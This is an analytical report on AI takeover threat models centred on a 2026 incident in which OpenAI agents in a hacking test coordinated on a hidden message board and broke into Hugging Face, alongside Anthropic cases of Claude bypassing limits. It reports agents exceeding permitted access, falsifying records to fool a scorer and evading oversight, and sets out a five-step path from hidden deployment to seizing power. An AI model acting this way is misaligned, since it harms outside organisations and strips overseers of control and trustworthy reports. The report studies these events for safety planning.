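A deployment is robust if it survives people's attempts to find it and shut it down, and the stronger the attempts it can survive, the more robust it is. 80,000 Hours explains that agents could hide a small deployment from a user who was not looking closely. But METR judged that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

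Keeping a deployment hidden is harder than starting one because every further action is another chance to make a mistake. If each risky action has a 2 per cent chance of prompting an investigation, an agent's chance of avoiding investigation is 82 per cent after ten such actions and 13 per cent after 100.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. Rein wrote 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude within a few days, or at most a few weeks. The model could do some damage in that time, such as planting weaknesses to exploit later, but staff would probably find and reverse most of the damage after catching it.

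METR's conclusion is a judgement about what agents could plausibly have done, since METR did not observe a rogue deployment. The four companies took part voluntarily, and each could withdraw without METR telling the public and could remove non-public information about itself. METR had the final say over the report, but it acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can therefore infer little from the result about other developers, or about which of the four was safest.

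The finding was also likely to be out of date soon. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Before it did, agents at one of the four companies attacked another business.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training left a note in May on an internal software service that many agents shared, asking for a file it could not access. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own, although OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. By late May, an internal team had noticed both an agent using this improvised message board and some forbidden internet access.

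On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known software weaknesses, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made the shared service unavailable. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and it took the service offline and tightened access. Leaders responsible for handling incidents still had not grasped how much the agents were communicating, and the company resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July.

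The next day, agents set up a new message board and some reached the public internet. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

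Each ExploitGym task required an agent to break into a program using a specified weakness, but perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used to break in. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

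The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents delegated parts of the work. Agents also volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail their own tests, because the results might help the group. These projects outlasted many of the agents that worked on them.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. By 22 July, Hugging Face had found no sign that they had altered its public models. Based on the known damage, the incident is probably a "deviation" on Apollo's scale, although 700 agents breaking into another company is much more alarming than most events in that category.

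According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents in the attack, including the coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the remaining access. It announced the break-in three days later, apparently without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

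OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face only because agents set off a separate alarm on 19 July by gaining wide access to OpenAI's own research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and realised that the two companies might be studying the same attack. OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face, then informed the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down all the work it knew of that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

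The timeline adds to METR's finding about robustness by showing that unauthorised activity can last a long time in a company able to stop it, if nobody in charge considers it important enough. OpenAI stopped most of the activity within days once it treated the problem as an emergency. By then, the agents had been communicating without permission for more than two months, and staff had twice investigated alarms without recognising the danger.

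### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, examining the attack. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts recording what individual agents did and thought. METR estimates that these transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

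METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

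The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious. The investigators never caught it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

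The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's systems. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These last two questions matter most for using the attack as evidence about takeover.

### Whether the agents went rogue

Several experts objected to the many headlines saying that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who thought the system had simply cheated to do what OpenAI asked. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University also attributed the failure to people, who had rewarded success, relaxed some of the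 usual security controls and underestimated the model's ability to find an unexpected route.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the attack completely. Khlaaf also argues that talk of the models' autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI, because it makes the products look powerful and hides the company's responsibility.

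The missed alarms in June and July support the criticism of OpenAI, but the claim that the agents only did as they were told fits poorly with what METR reported about a month after Woodward's comments. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness in one program. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but did it anyway. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in.

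Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that a model developed malicious goals of its own. The agents were misaligned in the first sense, whether or not OpenAI was also careless.

The OpenAI agents fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment less closely, because OpenAI had started them itself and most stopped when their test runs ended. But they turned more than a thousand separate tests into a joint project without human knowledge. This falls between one agent misbehaving and an independent population of AIs.

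### Cotra's path to takeover

After the investigation, Cotra judged that the attack was more than half way from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent that changed a test or opened a file of answers. Cotra was giving a personal view and describes a path that starts inside an AI company:

1. Agents set up a lasting, hidden deployment at the company.
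2. They compromise the systems that should detect them.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make those models serve its interests.
4. The company hands more and more work to AIs, until the group controls the company and the development of future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize power.

Cotra based the "more than half way" comparison on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how much they deceived. It is not a probability or a date. Cotra expected agents to become capable of a lasting hidden deployment within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027, but gave no date for a takeover.

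Takeover might remain unlikely even after a large advance along this scale, because the group would have to complete all five steps, and most of the evidence from July is about the earlier ones.

The July agents had many of the abilities needed for a lasting deployment. They communicated for days, shared tools and kept projects going after individual members stopped. Agents in late June had also given themselves lasting access to the shared service. But they generated so much activity that they brought the service down, and none of them seems to have planned for an OpenAI investigation. METR's tests had found the same weakness in February and March. Cotra responds that the July agents were hardly trying to hide from people and could easily have been more careful. That is plausible, but what they did conspicuously is only weak evidence that they could have done it undetected.

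**Compromising detection.** The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The alterations were all small, obvious experiments, and subtler ones would have been harder to spot. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. They did little to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have found plenty of evidence. OpenAI states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack, but it was not using them in these tests, so the agents did not defeat its best monitoring.

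**Recruiting newer models.** On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. One model therefore benefited from another's unauthorised work. This does not show that the two shared a goal, since the later agents could use the material for their own tests regardless of who had left it. Cotra's path requires much more, because the group would have to influence later models' goals. METR found no evidence either way on this, because it did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

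People can also stop this step early. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it. A hidden group would need the company to keep developing the group's descendants without anyone knowing there was anything to stop.

**Gaining control of the company.** AI companies are already handing more of their research to AI for ordinary commercial reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Delegation also happened in the investigation at OpenAI, where three experts had good reason to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol but relied on it because they could not have read the material without it.

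Delegation gives AIs influence, but a group of them controls a company only if people can no longer overrule it. Staff could keep some decisions for themselves, such as which data to train on, or check a sample of the AIs' work with another company's model. If they did neither, a misaligned group might gain control without breaking into any other systems.

**Seizing power.** The events of July provide no direct evidence about this step. A group that controlled one AI company would have achieved a partial takeover, but it would still face governments, armies and the AIs of rival companies. Its chances would depend on how much governments relied on that company's models and how soon they could replace them. An army that used the models to write reports could stop using them in a day, while one that used them to control its weapons and communications might be unable to fight without them. By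 this stage, though, the group might control far more capable models than any that exist today.

Cotra's path is therefore most convincing at the beginning, and its last two steps depend more on choices by companies and governments than on what the July agents did. Unlike the usual takeover story, the path doesn't require any AI to have a decisive strategic advantage at the start. Each success makes the next easier, and people could interrupt the process at many points. Cotra also fears that people may not get another warning this clear.

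### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic had problems similar to OpenAI's. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

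These models' actions were somewhat more excusable than those of the agents at OpenAI, because a model that mistakes a real company for an imaginary one is not knowingly harming it. The incidents are better evidence that people can lose track of what their AIs are doing than that AIs will knowingly cause harm. One took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. It had also bypassed limits on its own tool for retrieving web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White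 House.

Anthropic found that the cases had minimal effects and considered them much less serious than the four earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. As in the attack on Hugging Face, an AI went around an obstacle. But these cases also occurred in internal use, so the behaviour is not confined to hacking tests.

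It is difficult to say how common such behaviour is, because the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. For the September assessment, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to do anything similar.

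At OpenAI, by contrast, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board joined the attack. These figures describe different models and different kinds of misconduct, so they do not show which company's models are safer. But they suggest that an average rate can be a poor guide to what agents will do when they have an impossible task, a way to cheat and hundreds of other agents encouraging them.

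### Cheating and seeking power

The events of 2026 make one part of the graded view much more credible. AIs far too weak to take over will sometimes break into other organisations' systems, possibly in large groups. They can gain real but limited access, meet resistance and lose that access. Anyone who expects no serious trouble until an AI can win outright has to explain why these agents did not hold back.

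A defender of the threshold view can reasonably reply that these agents had nothing to wait for. In the model of timing used earlier, an AI acts early if it has little chance of lasting until a better opportunity and gains little by behaving well. An agent with an impossible task and a limited run meets both conditions, because it will soon stop running and will fail if it follows the rules. An AI that wanted to control the world's future could gain much more by waiting.

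The agents' willingness to risk their own tests for the group complicates this answer, because it suggests that at least some of them acted for something beyond their own scores. They might have valued their peers' success, or followed a habit of teamwork that OpenAI had trained into them. If it was a habit, the same agents might have cooperated just as readily on something harmless. METR did not design its investigation to separate these explanations.

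The attack cannot show how often AIs scheme, because a schemer waiting for a better chance would have had good reason to stay off the message board. The lack of any known bid for long-term power also does not show that no model would make one, because a patient schemer would have produced the same result as an honest model.

An AI that wants to pass tests could still try to take power. If it were much more capable than today's systems, it might find that the surest way to get a high score was to control the computers that did the scoring and the people who could change them. The July agents, in pursuit of a score, attacked an outside company because they thought this would tell them something about the scorer. A takeover would require far greater abilities than theirs, and probably an aim that lasted longer than one test.

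Researchers could look for that kind of aim in future incidents by checking whether agents keep their access after their tasks end, hide from people as well as from automated scorers, or try to influence the training of later models. If an agent kept protecting its secret access when it had no test left to pass, its behaviour would be very hard to explain as cheating.

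## Whether failed or partial attempts would give useful warning

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act in time. If weak AIs try to seize power and fail, people might get several such warnings before any AI could win. For a failed attempt to help, four things have to happen:

1. An AI makes an attempt before AIs are able to win.
2. People detect it.
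3. They understand what it means.
4. They respond well, and soon enough.

A warning is useful only if all four steps happen. If each step had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of a useful warning would be 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Someone can therefore think each step is fairly likely and still doubt that a warning would help.

### A rash AI among patient ones

An early attempt requires only one AI to overestimate its chances, and that attempt could alert people to the more careful schemers around it. This is sometimes called the "Leeroy Jenkins" argument, after a character in a well-known video of the game World of Warcraft who charges in alone while his team is still planning an attack and gets everyone killed.

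Suppose 1,000 misaligned AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare for a takeover. They actually need ten years, and about two-thirds of their estimates fall between eight and twelve. Most would wait roughly long enough, but the first attack would come from the AI with the lowest estimate, typically after about three and a half years. Even with only three AIs, it would typically come after a little more than eight years.

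The example assumes that the AIs make independent mistakes. Copies of one model might all make nearly the same estimate, and then having 1,000 of them would hardly make an early attack more likely. A careful AI might also notice a rash one preparing to attack and quietly stop it. Or the rash attack might push the careful AIs to act immediately, so that the warning would come at the same time as several other attacks.

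There may also be no early attempt. AI capability could jump past the levels at which an attempt might fail, or people might hand over so much power that no AI needs to seize it.

### Who notices

When an AI attacks another organisation, the victim has a strong reason to investigate, so people can learn of the attempt even if the AI's developer misses it. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had already reported the July attack to the police when OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

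Incidents that stay inside a company are easier to miss. An OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said that related incidents had been happening internally for a while, and that the company did not by default monitor the system on which it tested models. Even activity outside the company can go unreported for months. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, using it as a message board to share answers and ways to escape their test environments. Independent researchers published the evidence on 4 September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

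People cannot count on other AIs to warn them either. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the outside investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human about hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none of the agents did so.

Cotra doubts that people will get another warning as clear as the July attack, because later groups of agents may hide better and companies may play down what they find. If so, there may be only a short period in which agents are capable enough to do something alarming but careless enough for people to notice. Monitoring could also improve during that period, and a large operation is harder to hide than a small one. But agents that had learned to hide could do a lot of work inside a company before they needed to attack anyone outside it.

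The law does little to make companies share what they find. Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the July attack. The final version did not, so the public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

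### Deciding in advance what to look for

People may be more likely to recognise a warning if they agree beforehand on what counts as one. In its February 2026 report, the Institute for Security and Technology adapts a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War. The analysts listed the preparations an enemy would make before attacking, such as moving troops, and watched for them. The institute calls a behaviour worth watching for an indicator, and documented evidence of that behaviour an indication.

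The report lists seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations
- gradually drifting away from safe behaviour

It also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers see these behaviours only in experiments and controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment, measurable harm and three or more indicators in a single case. Co-author Ritika Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

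The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which fits level 1, but reached a real company. The agents acquired resources without permission, falsified records and got around the limits on their test, so an observer could reasonably count three indicators and choose level 4. But Hugging Face cut off their access within days, which suggests that the situation was still reversible and belonged no higher than level 3. The levels could help officials agree on what to monitor, but wouldn't resolve disagreements about how alarmed to be.

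The appearance of a single indicator is no longer informative, because the Institute had found evidence of all seven by February. Knowing how often they occur together would be more useful. The Institute also warns that AIs may already be in wide use by the time the level reaches 4, and may act faster than people can respond.

### Whether people understand what they see

Some AI risk campaigners argue that an incident becomes a warning only if people are prepared to see it as one. If officials have never heard a clear explanation of how humans might lose control of AI, they may treat an attack by rogue AI agents as ordinary hacking and respond with better cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two simulated AI crises and found a gap in participants' knowledge of what loss of control could lead to.

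The reaction to the July attack gives this argument some support. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 100 companies signed a call on 27 August for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, though it contained no binding commitments. Better defences would help against AI agents as well as criminals, but building them would not reveal why the agents had ignored their instructions.

Preparation can also mislead people, because someone who expects an AI takeover may mistake any break-in for one, even when the agents are only trying to pass a test. Early accounts can get important details wrong. Until the outside investigators published their findings on 26 August, Platformer and others believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, when the agents were trying to learn how to fool its scorer. Correcting that mistake took more than a month and unusual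 access to the agents' transcripts.

Frequent small incidents could make people less alarmed. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the Institute's report, says people often dismiss worrying behaviour in AI products as "glitches". A clumsy attempt might even reassure them that rogue AIs are easy to beat. A series of increasingly capable attempts would be much harder to dismiss, but only if people knew about the earlier ones.

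### What learning is worth

Suppose that AIs make ten attempts to take over, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. If defenders learn nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If defenders instead learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, to 10 per cent, then 5 per cent and so on, the overall chance falls to about 35 per cent.

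More than half of that remaining risk comes from the first attempt, which learning from later failures cannot reduce. Slower learning helps much less. If defenders cut the chance by only a tenth after each failure, the total risk is about 75 per cent.

These figures assume that defenders detect every failure and can improve their defences before the next attempt. They also assume that each failed attempt leaves society able to respond, and that the AIs do not get stronger. If each new AI were twice as likely as the last to succeed against the same defences, halving the chance after every failure would only cancel out that increase, and the total would return to 89 per cent.

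The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, apart from what defenders learn. If all ten relied on the same weakness, so that either all would succeed or all would fail, the chance of a takeover would be 20 per cent even if nobody learned anything. Real attempts would probably fall between these two cases.

A strong reaction is not always a good one. After the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, governments changed airport security for decades. The Chernobyl disaster slowed the growth of nuclear power, though its death toll was fairly low. These examples suggest that people can respond forcefully to a frightening event, but they don't suggest that people choose the measures that would best prevent the next one. After a failed attempt, an AI company might patch the weakness its agents had used without addressing why they used it.

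### What was already under way in July 2026

The response to the attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of how people react to such a warning. But some of what companies and governments did after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July would probably have happened anyway.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the pressure back to April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The American government began acting as a gatekeeper for new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

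Calls for a slowdown had also begun. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down". On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The agents were already using their message board by then, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed anything.

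### What the attack changed

The clearest effects were at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training. On 26 August OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

Other organisations also found problems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after searching its test records. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In one case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The July attack probably prompted these organisations to look and, if so, detecting one failure helped people find others.

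In Congress, 30 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. Representative Greg Casar, who led the group, called the company's reply "insufficient" and demanded full answers, including the logs. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation in September, criticising OpenAI for continuing its tests after discovering that agents had compromised the test environment. Both inquiries responded directly to the attack, but inquiries alone do not make another attack less likely.

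The effect on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is harder to judge. Its signatories, all employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, because no company or country wants to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

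The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure and attracted nearly 1,400 signatures, but it does not mention the attack. Its main concern is that AI could soon automate AI research, which Anthropic had already raised in June. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that many signatories probably felt a general unease with several causes. The attack may well have brought the letter more signatures and attention, but the letter's argument does not depend on it.

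### From calls to action

Calls for a slowdown grew in September. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman agreed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

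Anthropic later delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weak evidence that the July attack worked as a warning, though the attack had helped make slowing down a respectable idea.

The six-week delay may also have little effect on the overall pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors did not have to stop. The extra weeks could still make Anthropic's next model safer, but the estimate supports the letter's claim that a company achieves little by slowing down alone.

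After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A working channel could make officials less likely to blame China for a rogue AI's attack, a mistake that RAND's exercise showed could be very damaging. The July attack may have made the need for such a channel more obvious, but the two governments also had other reasons to talk about AI.

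Congress had passed no law in response by early December. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules. Members of Congress had also put forward three other major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

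One of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it that month, those measures would not have started until about June 2028, more than a year after the date by which Cotra expected agents to be capable of a lasting hidden deployment.

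## Which threat model safety planning should use

Governments and companies have to choose safety measures before anyone knows whether or how AIs will seek power. They could plan around a decisive takeover that people cannot reverse, or around a range of attempts that includes failures and partial successes. The choice depends on how much harm each measure would prevent, not just on which scenario is more likely.

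Forecasts are too unreliable to settle which threat model safety planning should use. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters debated extinction risk for months, but their estimates did not converge. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures instead of planning for only one.

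### Expected deaths

People who plan around the decisive case usually argue that its stakes outweigh everything else. Suppose that a successful takeover would kill all 8.3 billion people and a failed attempt would kill 10 million. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, success accounts for more of the expected deaths than failure when:

8.3 billion × *p* > 10 million × (1 − *p*)

Success accounts for more than half of expected deaths whenever *p* is above about 0.12 per cent, and for 89 per cent of them when *p* is 1 per cent. A planner who thinks nearly every attempt would fail could still have reason to worry mostly about the rare success.

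The break-even chance depends on how bad success would be.

| What a successful takeover does | Cost, in deaths or their equivalent | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 8.3 billion | 0.12% |
| Kills half of humanity | 4.15 billion | 0.24% |
| Kills 1 per cent of humanity | 83 million | 10.8% |
| Kills nobody, but the planner counts lost control as equal to 1 billion deaths | 1 billion | 0.99% |
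| Kills everyone, and the planner also counts 100 billion future lives | 108.3 billion | 0.009% |

Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity therefore changes the comparison little. A takeover that spared nearly everyone would change it a lot if only deaths counted. If a successful takeover killed nobody, failed attempts would account for all the expected deaths, even though humanity might permanently lose control of its future. Most people who worry about takeover would want to count that loss too, but there is no agreed way to value it. Valuing it highly enough would make even a one in 10,000 chance of a successful takeover outweigh the failed attempts.

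Failures could also be far more common than attempts that might succeed. Suppose one strong AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 830 million expected deaths. If each failure by a weaker AI killed 10 million people, it would take about 83 failures to cause as many deaths. Those failures would kill a tenth of humanity, and governments would probably have stopped AI development long before then. If a typical failure killed 100 people, it would take about eight million failures.

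A failed takeover attempt can also weaken society before the next one or serve as a warning, and these effects may matter more than the deaths it causes directly. If a failed attempt raises the chance of later extinction by one percentage point, it adds 83 million expected deaths, about eight times the number it kills directly. If it lowers the chance by one point, it prevents more expected deaths than it causes. Because failed attempts can change the chance of extinction, even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to study them.

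### What effort can change

The threat that causes most of the expected deaths should not necessarily get most of the budget. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a separate 50 per cent chance of making a failed attempt that kills 10 million. The expected deaths are 83 million from extinction and 5 million from the failed attempt. A programme that halves the toll of the failed attempt saves 2.5 million people in expectation. Spending the same money on preventing extinction would save as many if it cut the probability from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent, but it would be very hard to tell whether research on a superintelligence that does not exist yet had achieved a reduction that small.

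An option to slow AI development could help a great deal in the decisive case. In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, considers scenarios in which humanity survives only if it slows down. Anyone who finds these scenarios realistic but rejects restraint is in effect accepting that humanity would not survive them.

Carlsmith also doubts that rivals must race whatever the other does. In one example, countries A and B could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if A builds it first, 60 per cent if B does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If B is rushing, A has good reason to rush too. But if B holds back, rushing would raise A's risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent. Both might then prefer to go slowly, provided each believes the other will.

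Slowing down could also do harm. Carlsmith fears that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. These harms could occur even if no AI was ever going to attempt a takeover.

### Strong defences against weak attackers

Defences that could work against a very strong AI would often work against a weaker one. A data centre that a superintelligence could not escape would also contain today's agents, and an AI that shared human aims would have no reason to attempt a takeover of any size.

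But some defences are too destructive to use against a small threat. No government would shut down a national power grid to remove a few rogue copies from rented servers. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and reset quickly, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading. If AI agents were exhausting a market by reacting to one another, disconnecting them would end the problem. A hostile AI would adapt, so stopping it would require Gruetzemacher's escalating measures instead.

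Other proposals cover only AIs that do not exist yet. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might prevent a decisive takeover, but they would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether visible failures distract people

Planning around small failures could draw effort away from large, hidden ones. OpenAI's response to the July attack only weakly supports this worry. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published in August, cites the attack and the growing hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra, as signs of increasing risk. OpenAI planned to secure its research systems, monitor more of its models' reasoning and advance its alignment research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting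 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

The visible failure in July led to alignment research and monitoring that could also help against an AI that hides its aims. The danger is that a company will judge this work by how well it prevents another failure like the one in July. A monitor that catches every agent leaving notes on a message board may still miss an agent that hides its aims without leaving notes.

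Planning for a range of attempts also makes it easier to discover mistakes. For example, later tests could disprove METR's expectation that rogue deployments would become much more robust within months. A prediction that nothing will happen before a decisive attempt is much harder to test. But the AIs that people catch may not be representative of the ones they miss.

### Company thresholds

Developers' safety policies list capabilities that call for stronger precautions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers AIs that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. An AI crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of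 a later global catastrophe.

The policy's main near-term concern is models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. This threshold therefore applies to fairly weak AIs, including ones that could not take over the world themselves, but its purpose is to prevent an irreversible outcome.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models while its precautions catch up. This should reduce misuse by customers, but it does much less to prevent sabotage inside the company if staff keep using the unreleased models.

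Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply before anyone observes the change it describes. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because AIs are doing much of the research. If a measure of progress normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the speed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November because of what it expected from future models. METR had calculated that figures in the company's unredacted August report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

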